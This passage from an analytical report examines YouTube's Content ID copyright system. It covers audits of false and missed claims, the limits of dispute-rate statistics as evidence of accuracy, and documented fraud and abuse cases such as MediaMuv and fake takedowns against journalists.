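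In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 YouTube parodies of songs that had been in the British charts. They listed the videos in January 2012 and checked in January 2013 and December 2016 which were still online. Over the whole period, 32.9 per cent came down.

That number is not an error rate. The law may protect parody, but a video can call itself a parody and still infringe. Britain also introduced its copyright exception for parody only in October 2014, during the study. The researchers wanted to know what made copyright owners act, not whether each removal was lawful, so they used a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a video changes its risk of removal over time.

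Music companies had told the British government that parodies could replace sales of the original, cost them licensing income and damage the integrity of their songs. If those worries drove removals, parodies of the most popular songs and parodies likely to harm an artist's reputation should have been removed more often. The researchers found no such pattern, and the genre of the music and the production quality of the parody mattered more. This suggests that owners were not carefully selecting the videos that hurt them most, though it doesn't prove that any particular removal was wrong.

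In *Playing with machines*, Gray and Suzor (2020) used machine learning on a far larger dataset, 76.7 million videos, to explore how YouTube enforces copyright across different types of content. They describe such enforcement systems as notoriously difficult to understand and hold to account. A dataset of this size can reveal patterns in which videos disappear, but size alone doesn't show which removals were wrong. Judging that requires knowing what rights existed in the video and whether the uploader had permission.

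Even counting removals is difficult. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) reports that YouTube's explanations hide many copyright removals, based on a comparison of 83,676 videos in Germany and France. YouTube often gave an unknown reason or said that the uploader's account no longer existed. The researchers argue that copyright was often an indirect cause in these cases, which is plausible because repeated copyright strikes can end an account. But people also delete their own accounts, and YouTube closes accounts for other offences, so outsiders can't add all of these videos to the copyright total.

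Studies of removals also miss most of what Content ID does. Erickson and Kretschmer's figures count a parody as still online after four years even if a record company took all its advertising money. The audit avoided this problem by using private uploads, which let the researchers see every claim, including those that removed nothing.

### Infringements that Content ID misses

Copyright owners, by contrast, complain that these systems let too much through, and the audit strongly supports them. Content ID failed to claim 1,814 of the 4,000 protected recordings, or 45.4 per cent. This is close to the share of classical recordings that it wrongly claimed, but only by coincidence. The two rates come from very different music, so they should not be combined to conclude that the system is only slightly better than chance.

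The misses were concentrated among smaller labels. Content ID claimed about 90 per cent of recordings from the three major groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, but only about 51 per cent of the others. The most popular independent recordings were 67 percentage points more likely to be claimed than the least popular, compared with a difference of about 25 points for major-label recordings. Obscure major-label songs therefore get much of the protection that independent musicians get only for popular songs.

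The software's failure to recognise songs in its database explains little of the shortfall in correct claims. If it missed one in ten of those songs, the most pessimistic figure that Arnórsson and colleagues take from Google's tests, correcting for that would raise the share of recordings with a correct claim only from 53.5 to 59.5 per cent. Most of the missed songs were probably not in the database in a usable form, or their owners had chosen not to make claims.

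Some owners make that choice for sensible reasons. The distributor DistroKid charges $4.95 a year to enrol a single in Content ID and keeps 20 per cent of the revenue it collects, so a song must bring in more than $6 a year before its owner gains anything. CD Baby charges no separate fee but keeps 30 per cent. Other musicians may not know the system exists, and some want to use it directly but can't get access. The audit can't separate these groups, so we shouldn't assume that every missed recording is an injustice to its owner.

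The 45 per cent is also a share of tracks, not of the times people use them. In Britain, the most popular 1 per cent of tracks account for at least three quarters of streams. If uploaders choose music in a similar way, Content ID probably catches a much larger share of actual infringements than of the songs in the audit. That is more reassuring for the industry as a whole than for a musician with one moderately successful song, who may find it in other people's videos and receive nothing.

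Outside YouTube, copyright owners are often in a worse position. The rightsholders Urban and colleagues interviewed considered takedown notices essential but inadequate against large-scale piracy. They were especially frustrated by foreign sites that ignore the notices and are beyond the reach of American courts. More than two thirds of the requests in the sample targeted sites for finding or sharing files, which supports the rightsholders' account of what they were fighting. A company facing millions of illegal links has an understandable reason to automate its requests and accept some mistakes.

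Existing copyright filters often remove lawful material and leave infringing material online (Segura Moreiras, 2025). With a fixed database, a stricter matching rule produces fewer false claims and misses more infringements. But the audit suggests that many misses come from songs that are absent from the database. Adding them would catch more infringement without loosening the matching rule.

Wider access would carry its own risks. Each new reference file is another that an innocent upload could resemble, and more people who register music they don't own would gain access. To limit these risks, the audit suggests letting smaller owners find and report matches but requiring stronger proof of their rights before they can block a video or take its revenue.

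## What a low dispute rate shows

Since December 2021, YouTube has published how many claims Content ID makes, how many of them uploaders formally dispute, and how those disputes end. It does not publish an error rate. Uploaders dispute about half a per cent of claims, and people on both sides of the debate treat that number as evidence about errors.

Whether a low dispute rate is good evidence of accuracy depends on what outsiders can check with it. Transparency can mean simply that a company releases numbers about its own activity, or it can meet a stricter standard, that outsiders can use what the company releases to test whether its statements are true. Counts of claims and disputes easily meet the first standard. To let outsiders test its statements about accuracy, YouTube would have to release either enough detail about individual claims for someone else to judge them or the results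 of an independent check on a random sample.

### The published figures

According to YouTube's annual figures, reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims that year and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 per cent. Uploaders won 67.42 per cent of the disputes. Some of those who lost appealed, and they won 75 per cent of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter notification, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit.

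Fewer than 107 lawsuits resulted from 2.5 billion claims. YouTube says it is "not a court of law" and can't determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a valid licence. Those lawsuits are therefore almost the only cases in which someone independent might decide whether a claim was right.

The dispute rate has barely moved since the first report:

| Period | Claims | Dispute rate | Disputes won by uploaders |
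|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 723 million | 0.51% | 60% |
| January–June 2022 | 758 million | 0.49% | over 55% |
| July–December 2022 | 826 million | under 0.5% of automated claims | over 60% |
| January–June 2023 | 980 million | 0.40% | – |
| July–December 2023 | 1,016 million | 0.41% | 66% |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | about 0.54% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |

The rows for 2022 and late 2023 come from YouTube's own reports. Tubefilter (2021) gives the exact counts for early 2021, although it misprints the dispute rate as 0.05 per cent. The early 2023 figures come from two TorrentFreak articles, *YouTube Content ID Copyright Claims Increased 25% in a Year* and *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024).

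TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* says that uploaders won over 65 per cent of disputes in 2024, while its article a year later says 70 per cent. These figures probably don't conflict, because YouTube seems to use phrases like "over 65%" as round minimums. It used that phrase for the second half of 2023, when its chart showed 66.39 per cent. The 70 per cent is probably the better figure for 2024. TorrentFreak's estimate of 22 million disputes that year is a maximum, based on YouTube's statement that uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of claims. The more exact rates in the same article imply about 12 million.

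An average half-year in 2025 had about 73 per cent more claims and about 73 per cent more disputes than the first half of 2021. Uploaders also now win somewhat more often. Claims may have become less accurate, uploaders may be choosing their disputes more carefully, or claimants may be letting more disputes lapse. The published totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

### From disputes to errors

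A low dispute rate could mean that few claims are wrong. YouTube tells uploaders when their videos receive a claim, and they have a reason to dispute a wrong one because they could lose the video or its income. They dispute only about one claim in 200, so by this reasoning no more than about one in 200 can be wrong.

A low dispute rate shows that wrong claims are rare only if nearly everyone who receives one disputes it. Some people don't, because they fear a strike, have little money at stake or don't know they are in the right, and the dispute rate doesn't show how many.

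Uploaders won 67.42 per cent of 12.8 million disputes in 2025, which is about 8.7 million reversals, or 0.35 per cent of all claims. Suppose that every reversed claim was wrong, and that every wrong claim is reversed if the uploader disputes it. The share of all claims that are wrong is then:

error rate = share of claims reversed ÷ share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute

| Wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Error rate | Wrong claims in 2025 |
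|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in fifty | 17% | 433 million |

YouTube would report the same number of reversals in all three cases, so we can't tell from the dispute rate whether the system is almost always right or is wrong about a sixth of the time. To find out, we would need to know how often people dispute wrong claims, and YouTube doesn't publish that.

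The audit's results, combined with two guesses about what people upload, gave error rates of 1.7 and 8.5 per cent. The lower rate would roughly fit YouTube's reversals if uploaders disputed about one wrong claim in five, and the higher rate if they disputed about one in 25. Neither proportion seems implausible.

The calculation also assumes that a reversed claim was wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as successful whether the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire. Some expired claims were correct, so counting them all as errors exaggerates the problem. But a claimant can also let a bad claim expire by ignoring the dispute, so excluding all expired claims would miss real errors.

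In Berkowitz's study, claimants actively released only eight of the 29 disputed claims. Twenty-nine cases are too few to establish that the same proportions hold across YouTube, but if they did, claimants would have actively released about 2.4 million claims in 2025, or 0.1 per cent of all claims. The three error rates in the table would then fall to about 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent.

Some wrong claims also survive a dispute, because the claimant decides the first dispute and can refuse to release the claim. About 4.2 million disputes failed in 2025. In the second half of 2023, uploaders did not appeal 94 per cent of failed disputes. Those who appealed a refusal in 2025 mostly won, so the claimant's first answer is weak evidence that the claim was right. Even if every disputed claim in 2025 had been wrong, the figure in the first row of the table would rise only to 0.51 per cent. By far the biggest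 uncertainty is about the 99.5 per cent of claims that nobody disputed.

Some mistaken claims also end without a dispute. YouTube counts a claim as unchallenged when the uploader clears it by cutting the claimed material, so a pianist who deletes her own performance of Bach is counted the same way as someone who accepts a correct claim. The dispute figures also leave out claims that end because YouTube disables a bad reference file. YouTube says one such file can affect thousands of videos, but it does not report how many files it disables or how many claims it releases as a result.

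The people who dispute claims are not a random sample, and they presumably have better cases on average than the people who don't. It would therefore be just as mistaken to conclude from their 67 per cent success rate that two thirds of all claims are wrong. A high success rate and a low dispute rate would result if claims were usually right and the process worked well, but also if many people had good cases and only the most confident came forward.

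### How others have read the figures

YouTube takes the figures as good news. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), which introduced the first report, points to the low number of disputes, particularly for YouTube's automatic tools, and describes an ecosystem that balances the needs of creators, rightsholders and viewers. A later report adds that disputes are rare but YouTube's process provides "real recourse" when they happen.

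The second point has some support. If claimants rejected every dispute automatically, uploaders could not win most of them. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* makes this argument, though it questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a win for the uploader. But the uploader also wins when the claimant never looks at the dispute, so the success rate doesn't show how often anyone reconsiders a claim.

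In response to the first report, EFF wrote that the number of disputes "is hiding a lot". Creators told EFF they were afraid to dispute claims because they might lose their channels. One music reviewer accepts every claim and gives up most or all of the direct income from the videos because fighting could take months. People who make a living from videos told EFF they had nowhere else to go, so it rejects the idea that people must be satisfied because they keep uploading.

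EFF's interviews show that some people leave claims undisputed even when they believe they are in the right, so a low dispute rate does not prove that errors are rare. The interviews do not show that errors are common either, because EFF spoke to people with grievances and did not measure how typical they were.

Two writers on the Kluwer Copyright Blog disagreed about how much dispute figures understate unjustified claims. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021), Paul Keller treated the 2.2 million disputes that uploaders won in the first half of 2021 as the minimum number of unjustified actions. He thought the real number was probably much higher, because Urban and colleagues had found that few people use the complaint procedures when their lawful uploads are taken down. The lawyer Jan Bernd Nordemann replied in *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report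 2021* (2022) that overblocking is real in theory but that the rate of unjustified claims appears very low. He accepted that some uncertainty remained because people may not complain.

Keller and Nordemann used the same figure and both got the arithmetic right, but Keller emphasised the count and Nordemann the percentage. Keller's minimum may be too high, because some of the 2.2 million claims may have been correct claims that expired. Nordemann concluded from the claims that hundreds of millions of uploads infringed copyright. That assumes nearly all the undisputed claims were correct, which is the point in question. It also counts each claim as a separate video, although one video can receive several claims.

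Their disagreement matters for the law because Keller wanted strong safeguards before a filter acts, while Nordemann thought the figures supported a fast complaint procedure with human review afterwards. A complaint procedure can correct most of the errors if people dispute most wrong claims, but if they dispute one in fifty, even a perfect procedure would leave 98 per cent of the errors in place.

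Nordemann's best evidence comes from comparing YouTube's tools. YouTube screens requests from the public web form, which provides a measure of bad requests that doesn't depend on uploaders objecting. In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected about 13 per cent of web form requests as invalid or abusive, including some that made false claims of ownership. It rejected 1.3 per cent of requests from the bulk form that large rightsholders use. Uploaders sent counter notifications against 7.5 per cent of removals from the web form and 1.5 per cent of those from the bulk form. The web form had a higher rate of both bad requests and objections, so objection rates do seem to reflect the quality of requests to some extent.

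This comparison is harder to extend to Content ID. Uploaders stand to lose more from a removal and its strike than from a claim that only redirects advertising money, which probably explains part of the difference between 7.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Many objections are also poor. YouTube declined to forward about 76 per cent of the counter notifications it received in that period because they were incomplete or didn't explain why the uploader had a right to the material. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who thought that crediting the copyright owner was enough.

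A comparison within Content ID avoids the first of these problems. Uploaders disputed 1.13 per cent of manual claims in 2024 but only 0.54 per cent of automated ones, and both kinds go through the same dispute process. But as with Urban and colleagues' comparison of people and software, the people may have had the harder cases, since manual claims mostly cover videos that the software missed.

In its report for the first half of 2022, YouTube wrote that matching technology cannot take fair use and similar exceptions into account, but that manual claims still attracted more disputes than automated ones. In the same passage of the next report, YouTube left out the limitation and attributed the difference to years spent tuning its tools, although the dispute figures were much the same.

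A later post on the blog, *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, calls concerns about overblocking "not substantiated" but also describes 2.7 million reversed claims as abusive. The figures can't show that overblocking is rare or that millions of claims were abusive. YouTube reserves "abuse" for deliberate false assertions of ownership, and the 2.7 million include every claim that lapsed because the claimant didn't answer.

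### What YouTube leaves out

YouTube's report for the second half of 2023 follows claims through each stage, from the first notice to the last counter notification. Even so, it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge accuracy:

- YouTube gives the number of claimants but not their names, so nobody can see whether a few companies account for most of the reversed claims.
- It doesn't break down disputes by the uploader's reason, such as a licence, fair use or an expired copyright.
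- It doesn't separate the claims that claimants released from those that expired.
- It publishes the total paid to rightsholders but not how much money moved because of claims that were later reversed.
- It gives no figures by country or type of match, both of which Keller requested after the first report.
- It reports no check on a random sample of claims, including those that nobody disputed.

Some of these omissions are understandable. Claimants may regard their revenue as confidential, and a list of reference files could help people evade the filter. Neither reason applies to reporting released and expired claims separately, which would reveal nothing about any company and make the success rate much easier to interpret.

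A random check would help most because it is the only item on the list that would cover undisputed claims directly. YouTube says it can't determine ownership or licences, so it may not know its own error rate. But it could ask independent experts to examine a few thousand claims, using evidence from both the claimant and the uploader. Even if the experts couldn't resolve every case, they could count the clear errors and see how many of them the uploaders had disputed. That would supply the missing number in the calculation above.

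### What European law adds

YouTube publishes its copyright report voluntarily, but the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms moderate content, makes some reporting compulsory. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when YouTube received 422,018 copyright notices from people and organisations in the EU. These made up more than half of the 741,820 notices it received about illegal content. YouTube processed 221,631 of the 741,820 with no human involvement and typically acted in less than a day.

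These figures add a regional breakdown and a measure of human involvement, though Google does not say how many of the automatically processed notices concerned copyright. They also cover only notices that someone submitted. Content ID was making more than a billion claims every six months worldwide, so the 422,018 notices could include at most a tiny fraction of its activity.

Google compiles the figures itself, and outsiders can rarely spot a mistake in them. In the same report, it corrected an earlier count of child abuse notices on Google Maps from zero to 107, blaming a reporting error. Google deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers of the earlier report could not have known the zero was wrong.

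The Act goes further by requiring platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. However, an error rate calculated from successful complaints has the same problem as one calculated from disputes. Platforms must also explain their restrictions to the users affected and send those explanations, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry includes the grounds for a decision and whether the platform used automation. Researchers can therefore count and compare individual decisions, which they can't do with YouTube's totals. But the platform writes the entry and the database doesn't contain the video, so a researcher can see that a platform cited copyright but can't check whether the uploader had a licence.

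German copyright law offers a more promising route to the data. Nordemann points out that YouTube "is not neutral" and might choose which facts to publish to influence the debate over European rules. The German law he describes lets research organisations request relevant data from platforms for scientific work, unless the platform has overriding interests against it. The organisations must pay a reasonable amount towards the cost. With that access, researchers could choose their own sample instead of relying on the company's totals.

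### The disputes that fans remember

Public complaints are another source of evidence about copyright enforcement. In *Copyright at the margins*, Reynolds, Kaye and colleagues (2026) examined 149 copyright controversies recorded on Wikitubia, a fan-written wiki about YouTube and its creators. They coded each one for how contributors judged the use of other people's material and of YouTube's reporting tools.

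Contributors rarely discussed Content ID, although it accounts for over 99 per cent of copyright actions on YouTube. They wrote mostly about removal requests and other complaints that people had filed. They treated the controversies as political, economic or personal conflicts, and they judged whether enforcement was legitimate more by what they thought of its target than by legal principles.

This offers YouTube only limited support. A system that regularly made outrageous mistakes might be expected to appear more often, but the wiki is a poor place to look for ordinary ones. Fans are more likely to write about a feud between two well-known creators than a claim that takes a few dollars from an amateur pianist. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* also notes that creators can draw attention to a complaint much more easily if they already have an audience.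 The 149 cases therefore can't provide an error rate any more than YouTube's disputes can. A wrong claim enters YouTube's statistics as a reversal only if the uploader disputes it, and fans add it to the wiki only if they find it interesting, so many wrong claims could easily be missing from both.

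## False claims made on purpose

A claimant can be wrong in good faith, through carelessness or on purpose. A record label makes an honest mistake if it registers its own Bach recording and the software confuses that recording with someone else's. A publisher is careless if it registers a book without excluding the government report inside it. A fraudulent claimant knows the claim is false. Outsiders can see the claim but not what the claimant believed, so the same evidence often fits more than one of these explanations.

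American law makes the sender of a false removal request liable only for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posts short excerpts from city government meetings recorded by the local public access station. In September 2023, the station sent three removal requests against 15 of the group's videos. YouTube removed them and temporarily disabled the whole channel, days before a local election. The group sued, but a federal court ruled that claimants may act on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable and self-serving one (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, EFF). EFF represents the group and plans to appeal.

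The station had made the recordings, so the dispute was about fair use, not ownership. YouTube tells claimants to consider fair use before they request a removal, but it asks only some of them to confirm that they did. In the second half of 2023, YouTube turned down 0.42 per cent of web form requests because of a possible copyright exception. The failure in Waltham was therefore mostly in the claimant's own fair use check, and under this ruling a careless claimant has little legal reason to check more carefully.

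### Collecting other people's royalties

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv to collect royalties on music they didn't own. They falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona (*MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). Both men pleaded guilty. A federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison in June 2023 and Batista to 46 months a few weeks later.

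They looked for Latin music that nobody was monetising on YouTube and claimed it as their own (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*). Prosecutors said a 1979 song, "Me Llamas", earned them over $100,000 (Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists*).

MediaMuv had no Content ID access of its own and worked through an approved company that did. Its contract described it as the writer, publisher and copyright holder of thousands of songs. TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports that the men used forged documents to persuade both YouTube and the intermediary that they owned the rights.

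Two other safeguards did almost nothing to stop the scheme. Content ID can detect a conflict when two claimants register the same work, but the men had picked songs that no one else was claiming. Uploaders can dispute claims, but the software had correctly identified the songs in their videos, and most of them presumably had no licence, so they had little reason to care which company took the money. The artists lost money, but YouTube notifies the uploader when a video is claimed, not a songwriter who has never registered the song. This helps explain how the scheme lasted almost four years. It also means that a very large fraud can barely affect the dispute rate.

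About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay $3.37 million in restitution, roughly a seventh of what they took.

### The most frequent name in the audit

LatinAutorPerf, the claimant named most often in the audit's false claims, has not been convicted. Arnórsson and colleagues found its name on 81 of the 417 claims against classical recordings that YouTube's rules bar anyone from claiming. Universal's publishing arm came next with 40, followed by the distributor Kontor New Media with 39. LatinAutor and UBEM appeared only on claims that also named LatinAutorPerf, so counting them separately would exaggerate how concentrated the claims were.

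The researchers had decided in advance that false claims spread thinly across many companies would suggest ordinary errors in the data, while claims concentrated in a few would suggest deliberate or negligent misrepresentation. They concluded that LatinAutorPerf "systematically asserts rights over compositions it does not own or represent" and called the pattern consistent with copyfraud, which means falsely asserting copyright over works that are free to use. They also pointed to complaints from creators on Reddit. Their best evidence is the composer information on the claims. A claim on a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, listed the composer as Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.

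That label could fit either fraud or error. A fraudster might attach an old piece to a composer whose work is still in copyright somewhere. But a clerk or a faulty import could link a recording of Haydn to an entry for Bartók, and the claim would then be made in the name of whoever represents Bartók. LatinAutor is an umbrella body for authors' collecting societies in Latin America, which collect royalties for large numbers of songwriters. An organisation that combines many societies' catalogues could make far more errors than a single publisher without intending any of them.

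The false claims were moderately concentrated. About a fifth of them (81 of 417) named LatinAutorPerf, and the paper does not accuse Universal's publishing arm of fraud for its 40. But only 122 of the 417 were claims to compositions, the right that publishers and collecting societies normally assert. If all 81 claims naming LatinAutorPerf were of this type, they made up two thirds of the composition claims.

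The researchers make this charge without giving the organisation's side. Its records could help settle the matter by showing where the wrong composer names came from and whether anyone corrected them after complaints. The audit shows that the claims were wrong and that one name recurred, but not that anyone intended to deceive. Whether or not the claims were deliberate, Content ID accepted a claim to a Haydn composition without comparing it with a list of composers and their dates.

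### A singer's own recording

During the pandemic, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko". She later put it on YouTube, where it drew about 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026, YouTube removed it because a company called Media Nov Records had sent a removal request.

Shokin filed two counter notifications. YouTube rejected both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and advised her to contact the claimant, which didn't answer her. Gault (2026) reported the case for the news site 404 Media in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* and described Media Nov as running 500 channels full of AI-generated material.

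The company replied after 404 Media contacted it, and blamed its spam folder for the earlier silence. It asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew the request because, it said, the video had received no views, but it added that it was giving up no rights and still intended to sue. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that the video returned about a day later.

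This looks like fraud, but it may have been carelessness. Another company, Loopmasters, had unknowingly sold Shokin's voice in a pack of samples, and DJs had used it in dozens of tracks. If Media Nov distributes one of those tracks, its software could have matched the sample and treated her original as the copy. Media Nov also mentioned the composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. The folk song is free to use, but a modern arrangement can be protected. Corporate records show that Media Nov was founded in 2025, although its website gives the date as 1996. The false date hurts its credibility, but a new company can own old rights. The strongest evidence against Media Nov is that it never told 404 Media which of its works Shokin had supposedly copied.

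YouTube's handling of the counter notifications was the more serious failure. If it had forwarded one of them, Media Nov would have had to take legal action within ten business days to keep the video down. YouTube's screening is supposed to stop uploaders from sending baseless objections, but here it spared the claimant from having to prove its claim.

### Silencing a critic

Some claimants want a video removed and don't care about its revenue. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how Monitori, an investigative news outlet in Georgia, lost its YouTube channel after complaints from three accounts about three videos. One video showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. A complainant wrote that Monitori had copied his thumbnail design and images.

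A Monitori reporter contacted him, posing as a customer who wanted a channel removed. He said that he worked from India, that his "agency" charged between $3,000 and $5,000 for the service, and that another middleman had passed on the Monitori job. He didn't know who had ordered it. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video.

YouTube restored the channel. Facebook had meanwhile removed Monitori's page over another false complaint, but reversed its decision after Monitori objected. Instagram removed the page of Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, and later restored it. One of the complaints claimed copyright in a report on a presidential decree, and the reporters traced that complaint to a gamer in Pakistan.

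No one had verified that these complainants owned anything. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told OCCRP that platforms accept claims on superficial evidence, and that attackers can backdate a website to appear to have published first. YouTube's strike rule counts removal requests that appear valid, even if no one has proved infringement, so three short false statements could take down an outlet's whole archive. The customer may only want a temporary removal, if it lasts through an election or until a story is no longer news.

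### Strikes as threats and disguises

False claims can also be used for extortion. In early 2019, an anonymous blackmailer threatened at least two YouTubers with a third strike and offered to withdraw the existing ones for a payment in bitcoin, according to The Verge's *YouTube’s copyright strikes have become a tool for extortion*. YouTube identified a Nebraska man, Christopher Brady, and sued him that August. In *YouTube v. Brady*, it also alleged that he had used false takedown requests to learn another creator's home address, and that someone sent police there with a hoax emergency call soon afterward. The uploader's legal remedy created this danger, because a counter notification must include the sender's address. Brady settled and admitted sending dozens of false notices, which YouTube had acted on without checking his ownership.

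In *Bungie v. Minor*, filed in 2022, the game studio Bungie alleged that Nicholas Minor had sent YouTube 96 false removal requests while posing as the firm that protects Bungie's brand. Minor had received a genuine request over music he had uploaded from Bungie's game *Destiny*. According to Bungie, he then created Gmail addresses resembling the firm's and used them to request the removal of other players' videos and even Bungie's own. Players blamed the studio. Because Bungie owned the game, Minor only had to pretend to act for the studio, and YouTube did not confirm whether he represented it.

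Some claimants apply the same pressure with copyrights they do own. In January 2020, a media company told two YouTubers to pay $6,000 or risk losing their channel over four clips in their reaction videos, to which it had bought the rights (Gerken (2020)). In May 2025, the Indian YouTuber Mohak Mangal said that the news agency ANI had put strikes on his channel over clips of about ten seconds. He said its representative wanted roughly 4.5 to 5 million rupees, or more than $50,000, for a licence that would get the strikes removed. Other Indian YouTubers described similar demands.

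ANI denied extortion, said that using YouTube's strike system was a lawful way to protect its copyright, and sued Mangal for defamation. It has a reasonable point, since news agencies make money by selling footage, and a YouTuber who earns money from a video can't assume that the clips in it are free. Indian law allows "fair dealing" for purposes such as criticism and reporting current events, but a court has to decide whether a particular clip qualifies.

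In an ordinary sale, the fee for ten seconds of footage depends on the footage's value, but an owner whose channel has two strikes may pay up to the value of the whole channel, even with a good defence. The footage was ANI's, so YouTube's ownership check did not fail, but YouTube had no rule relating the penalty to the size or clarity of the infringement.

### A cheap way to keep a video offline

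Counter notifications are supposed to expose false claims, because few false claimants would pay for a federal lawsuit to keep a video down. But according to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, claimants can keep the video down by filing a claim with the Copyright Claims Board instead if the uploader is in the United States. The Board is a small-claims tribunal that opened within the U.S. Copyright Office in 2022. It can award up to $30,000, and claimants don't need a lawyer and pay at most $100 in fees.

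The person accused can opt out within 60 days, which ends the case unless the claimant goes to court. But the 60 days don't begin until the Board has approved the claim, often after the claimant has amended it, and the claimant has formally delivered it. Plagiarism Today's *How the Copyright Claims Board Counters DMCA Counternotices* explains that this can take many months, sometimes close to a year, and that the video stays offline throughout. An initial payment of $40 could therefore keep a video offline for months even if the claim has no merit. The delay is shorter for uploaders outside the United States, because the Board can't hear cases against them.

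Writing for EFF in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, Trendacosta (2026) warns that the Board now plays a part in a new attack on free expression. She writes that people can avoid the Board only "in theory", because opting out depends on their receiving instructions and a reminder. Someone who never sees these, or ignores them as a scam, can lose by default. By early 2024, about half of the Board's 18 final rulings were defaults (Authors Alliance, *A Copyright Small Claims Update*, 2024). The Board heard only one side in those cases, though this doesn't show that the claims were false.

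The Board's supporters reply that it makes a poor tool for trolls. Illusion of More's *Where Are All the Trolls at the CCB?* points out that the Board limits how many claims a person can file in a year, and can fine people who abuse it and bar them for a year. These limits should deter anyone who hopes to profit from hundreds of weak claims. They seem much less likely to stop a politician or a company that wants one embarrassing video offline, because that takes only one claim. They also don't prevent impersonation. Within a month of the Board's opening, someone filed a claim in the name of the broadcaster Sky, which said it was not involved (TorrentFreak's *Fake Sky Representative Abuses Copyright Claims Board to Target Pirate Streaming App*).

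### How many removal requests are fraudulent

YouTube judged more than 6 per cent of the removal requests it received through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership. It said the rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times that of its other removal tools. Figures reported by TorrentFreak imply that YouTube removed about 2.7 million videos through the form that year, so reviewers must have caught at least 160,000 attempts. Plagiarism Today reported that the share was over 8 per cent in the first half of 2021.

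YouTube describes four common types of abuser. Impersonators use a false name, as Bungie accused Minor of doing. "Reputation managers" try to remove allegedly defamatory material, competitors target rivals' legitimate videos, and "backdaters" pretend to have made something first. YouTube's *Tips for copyright removals* says the company closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

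The 6 per cent covers only attempts that YouTube recognised and rejected. A false request that succeeds, like those against Monitori, counts as an ordinary removal unless YouTube later reclassifies it. The true rate of attempted fraud could therefore be higher, and the figure doesn't show how many lawful videos came down. The 6 per cent could also include claimants who were confused rather than dishonest, because YouTube's reviewers judge intent from a form.

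The comparison between tools also leaves out Content ID, which YouTube counts separately from its removal tools, so it doesn't show how often claimants abuse that system.

### Who should have access

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one false reference file can do far more damage than one false removal request. It reviews its partners regularly and moves some to less powerful tools, which may be why the number of partners with access fell slightly in 2025.

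Restricting direct access hurts small owners, whose music the audit found much less likely to be claimed than the major labels'. They can pay a distributor to act for them, but this option also weakens the security argument for the restriction. MediaMuv was not an approved company, yet it collected $23.4 million through one. The restriction limits how many companies YouTube has to supervise, but it doesn't limit how many people can submit claims through those companies.

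Exclusion from Content ID can even make fraud easier. MediaMuv looked for songs that nobody had registered, which tend to belong to the artists Content ID serves worst. If the real owners had registered first, the false registrations would have conflicted with theirs, and someone could have investigated. Wider access would therefore prevent some frauds but enable others. Arnórsson and colleagues worry more about the frauds it would enable, because they found apparent copyfraud even under the present restrictions.

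They suggest several alternatives to opening Content ID to everyone. YouTube could publish clear criteria for access and let rejected applicants appeal. Small owners could join through collective schemes that cost less than today's intermediaries. Regulators could require intermediaries to disclose their fees, submit to audits and meet standards for handling disputes. The MediaMuv case particularly supports audits, because the forged documents fooled two parties, one of them an intermediary. Platforms, owners or users would have to pay for these measures.

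YouTube's figures offer some support for the audit's other idea, which was to let more owners find matches without letting them block videos or take revenue. In late 2023, roughly 400 times as many users had access to the Copyright Match Tool as to Content ID. YouTube judged 0.96 per cent of removal requests from the Match Tool to be abusive, compared with 6.17 per cent from the web form. Part of the difference is probably that Match Tool users must belong to YouTube's partner programme or have made a valid removal request before, and they may have a channel to lose. Even so, YouTube has given its matching technology to millions of people without attracting abuse at the web form's rate.

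## How a claim is disputed and why few people do it

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can, in practice, get someone who doesn't benefit from it to review and change it. YouTube uploaders can object through a dispute, an appeal or a counter notification. The claimant, who usually collects the video's advertising money, decides the first two. No independent person has to consider whether the claim is right unless the case goes to court, and hardly any do.

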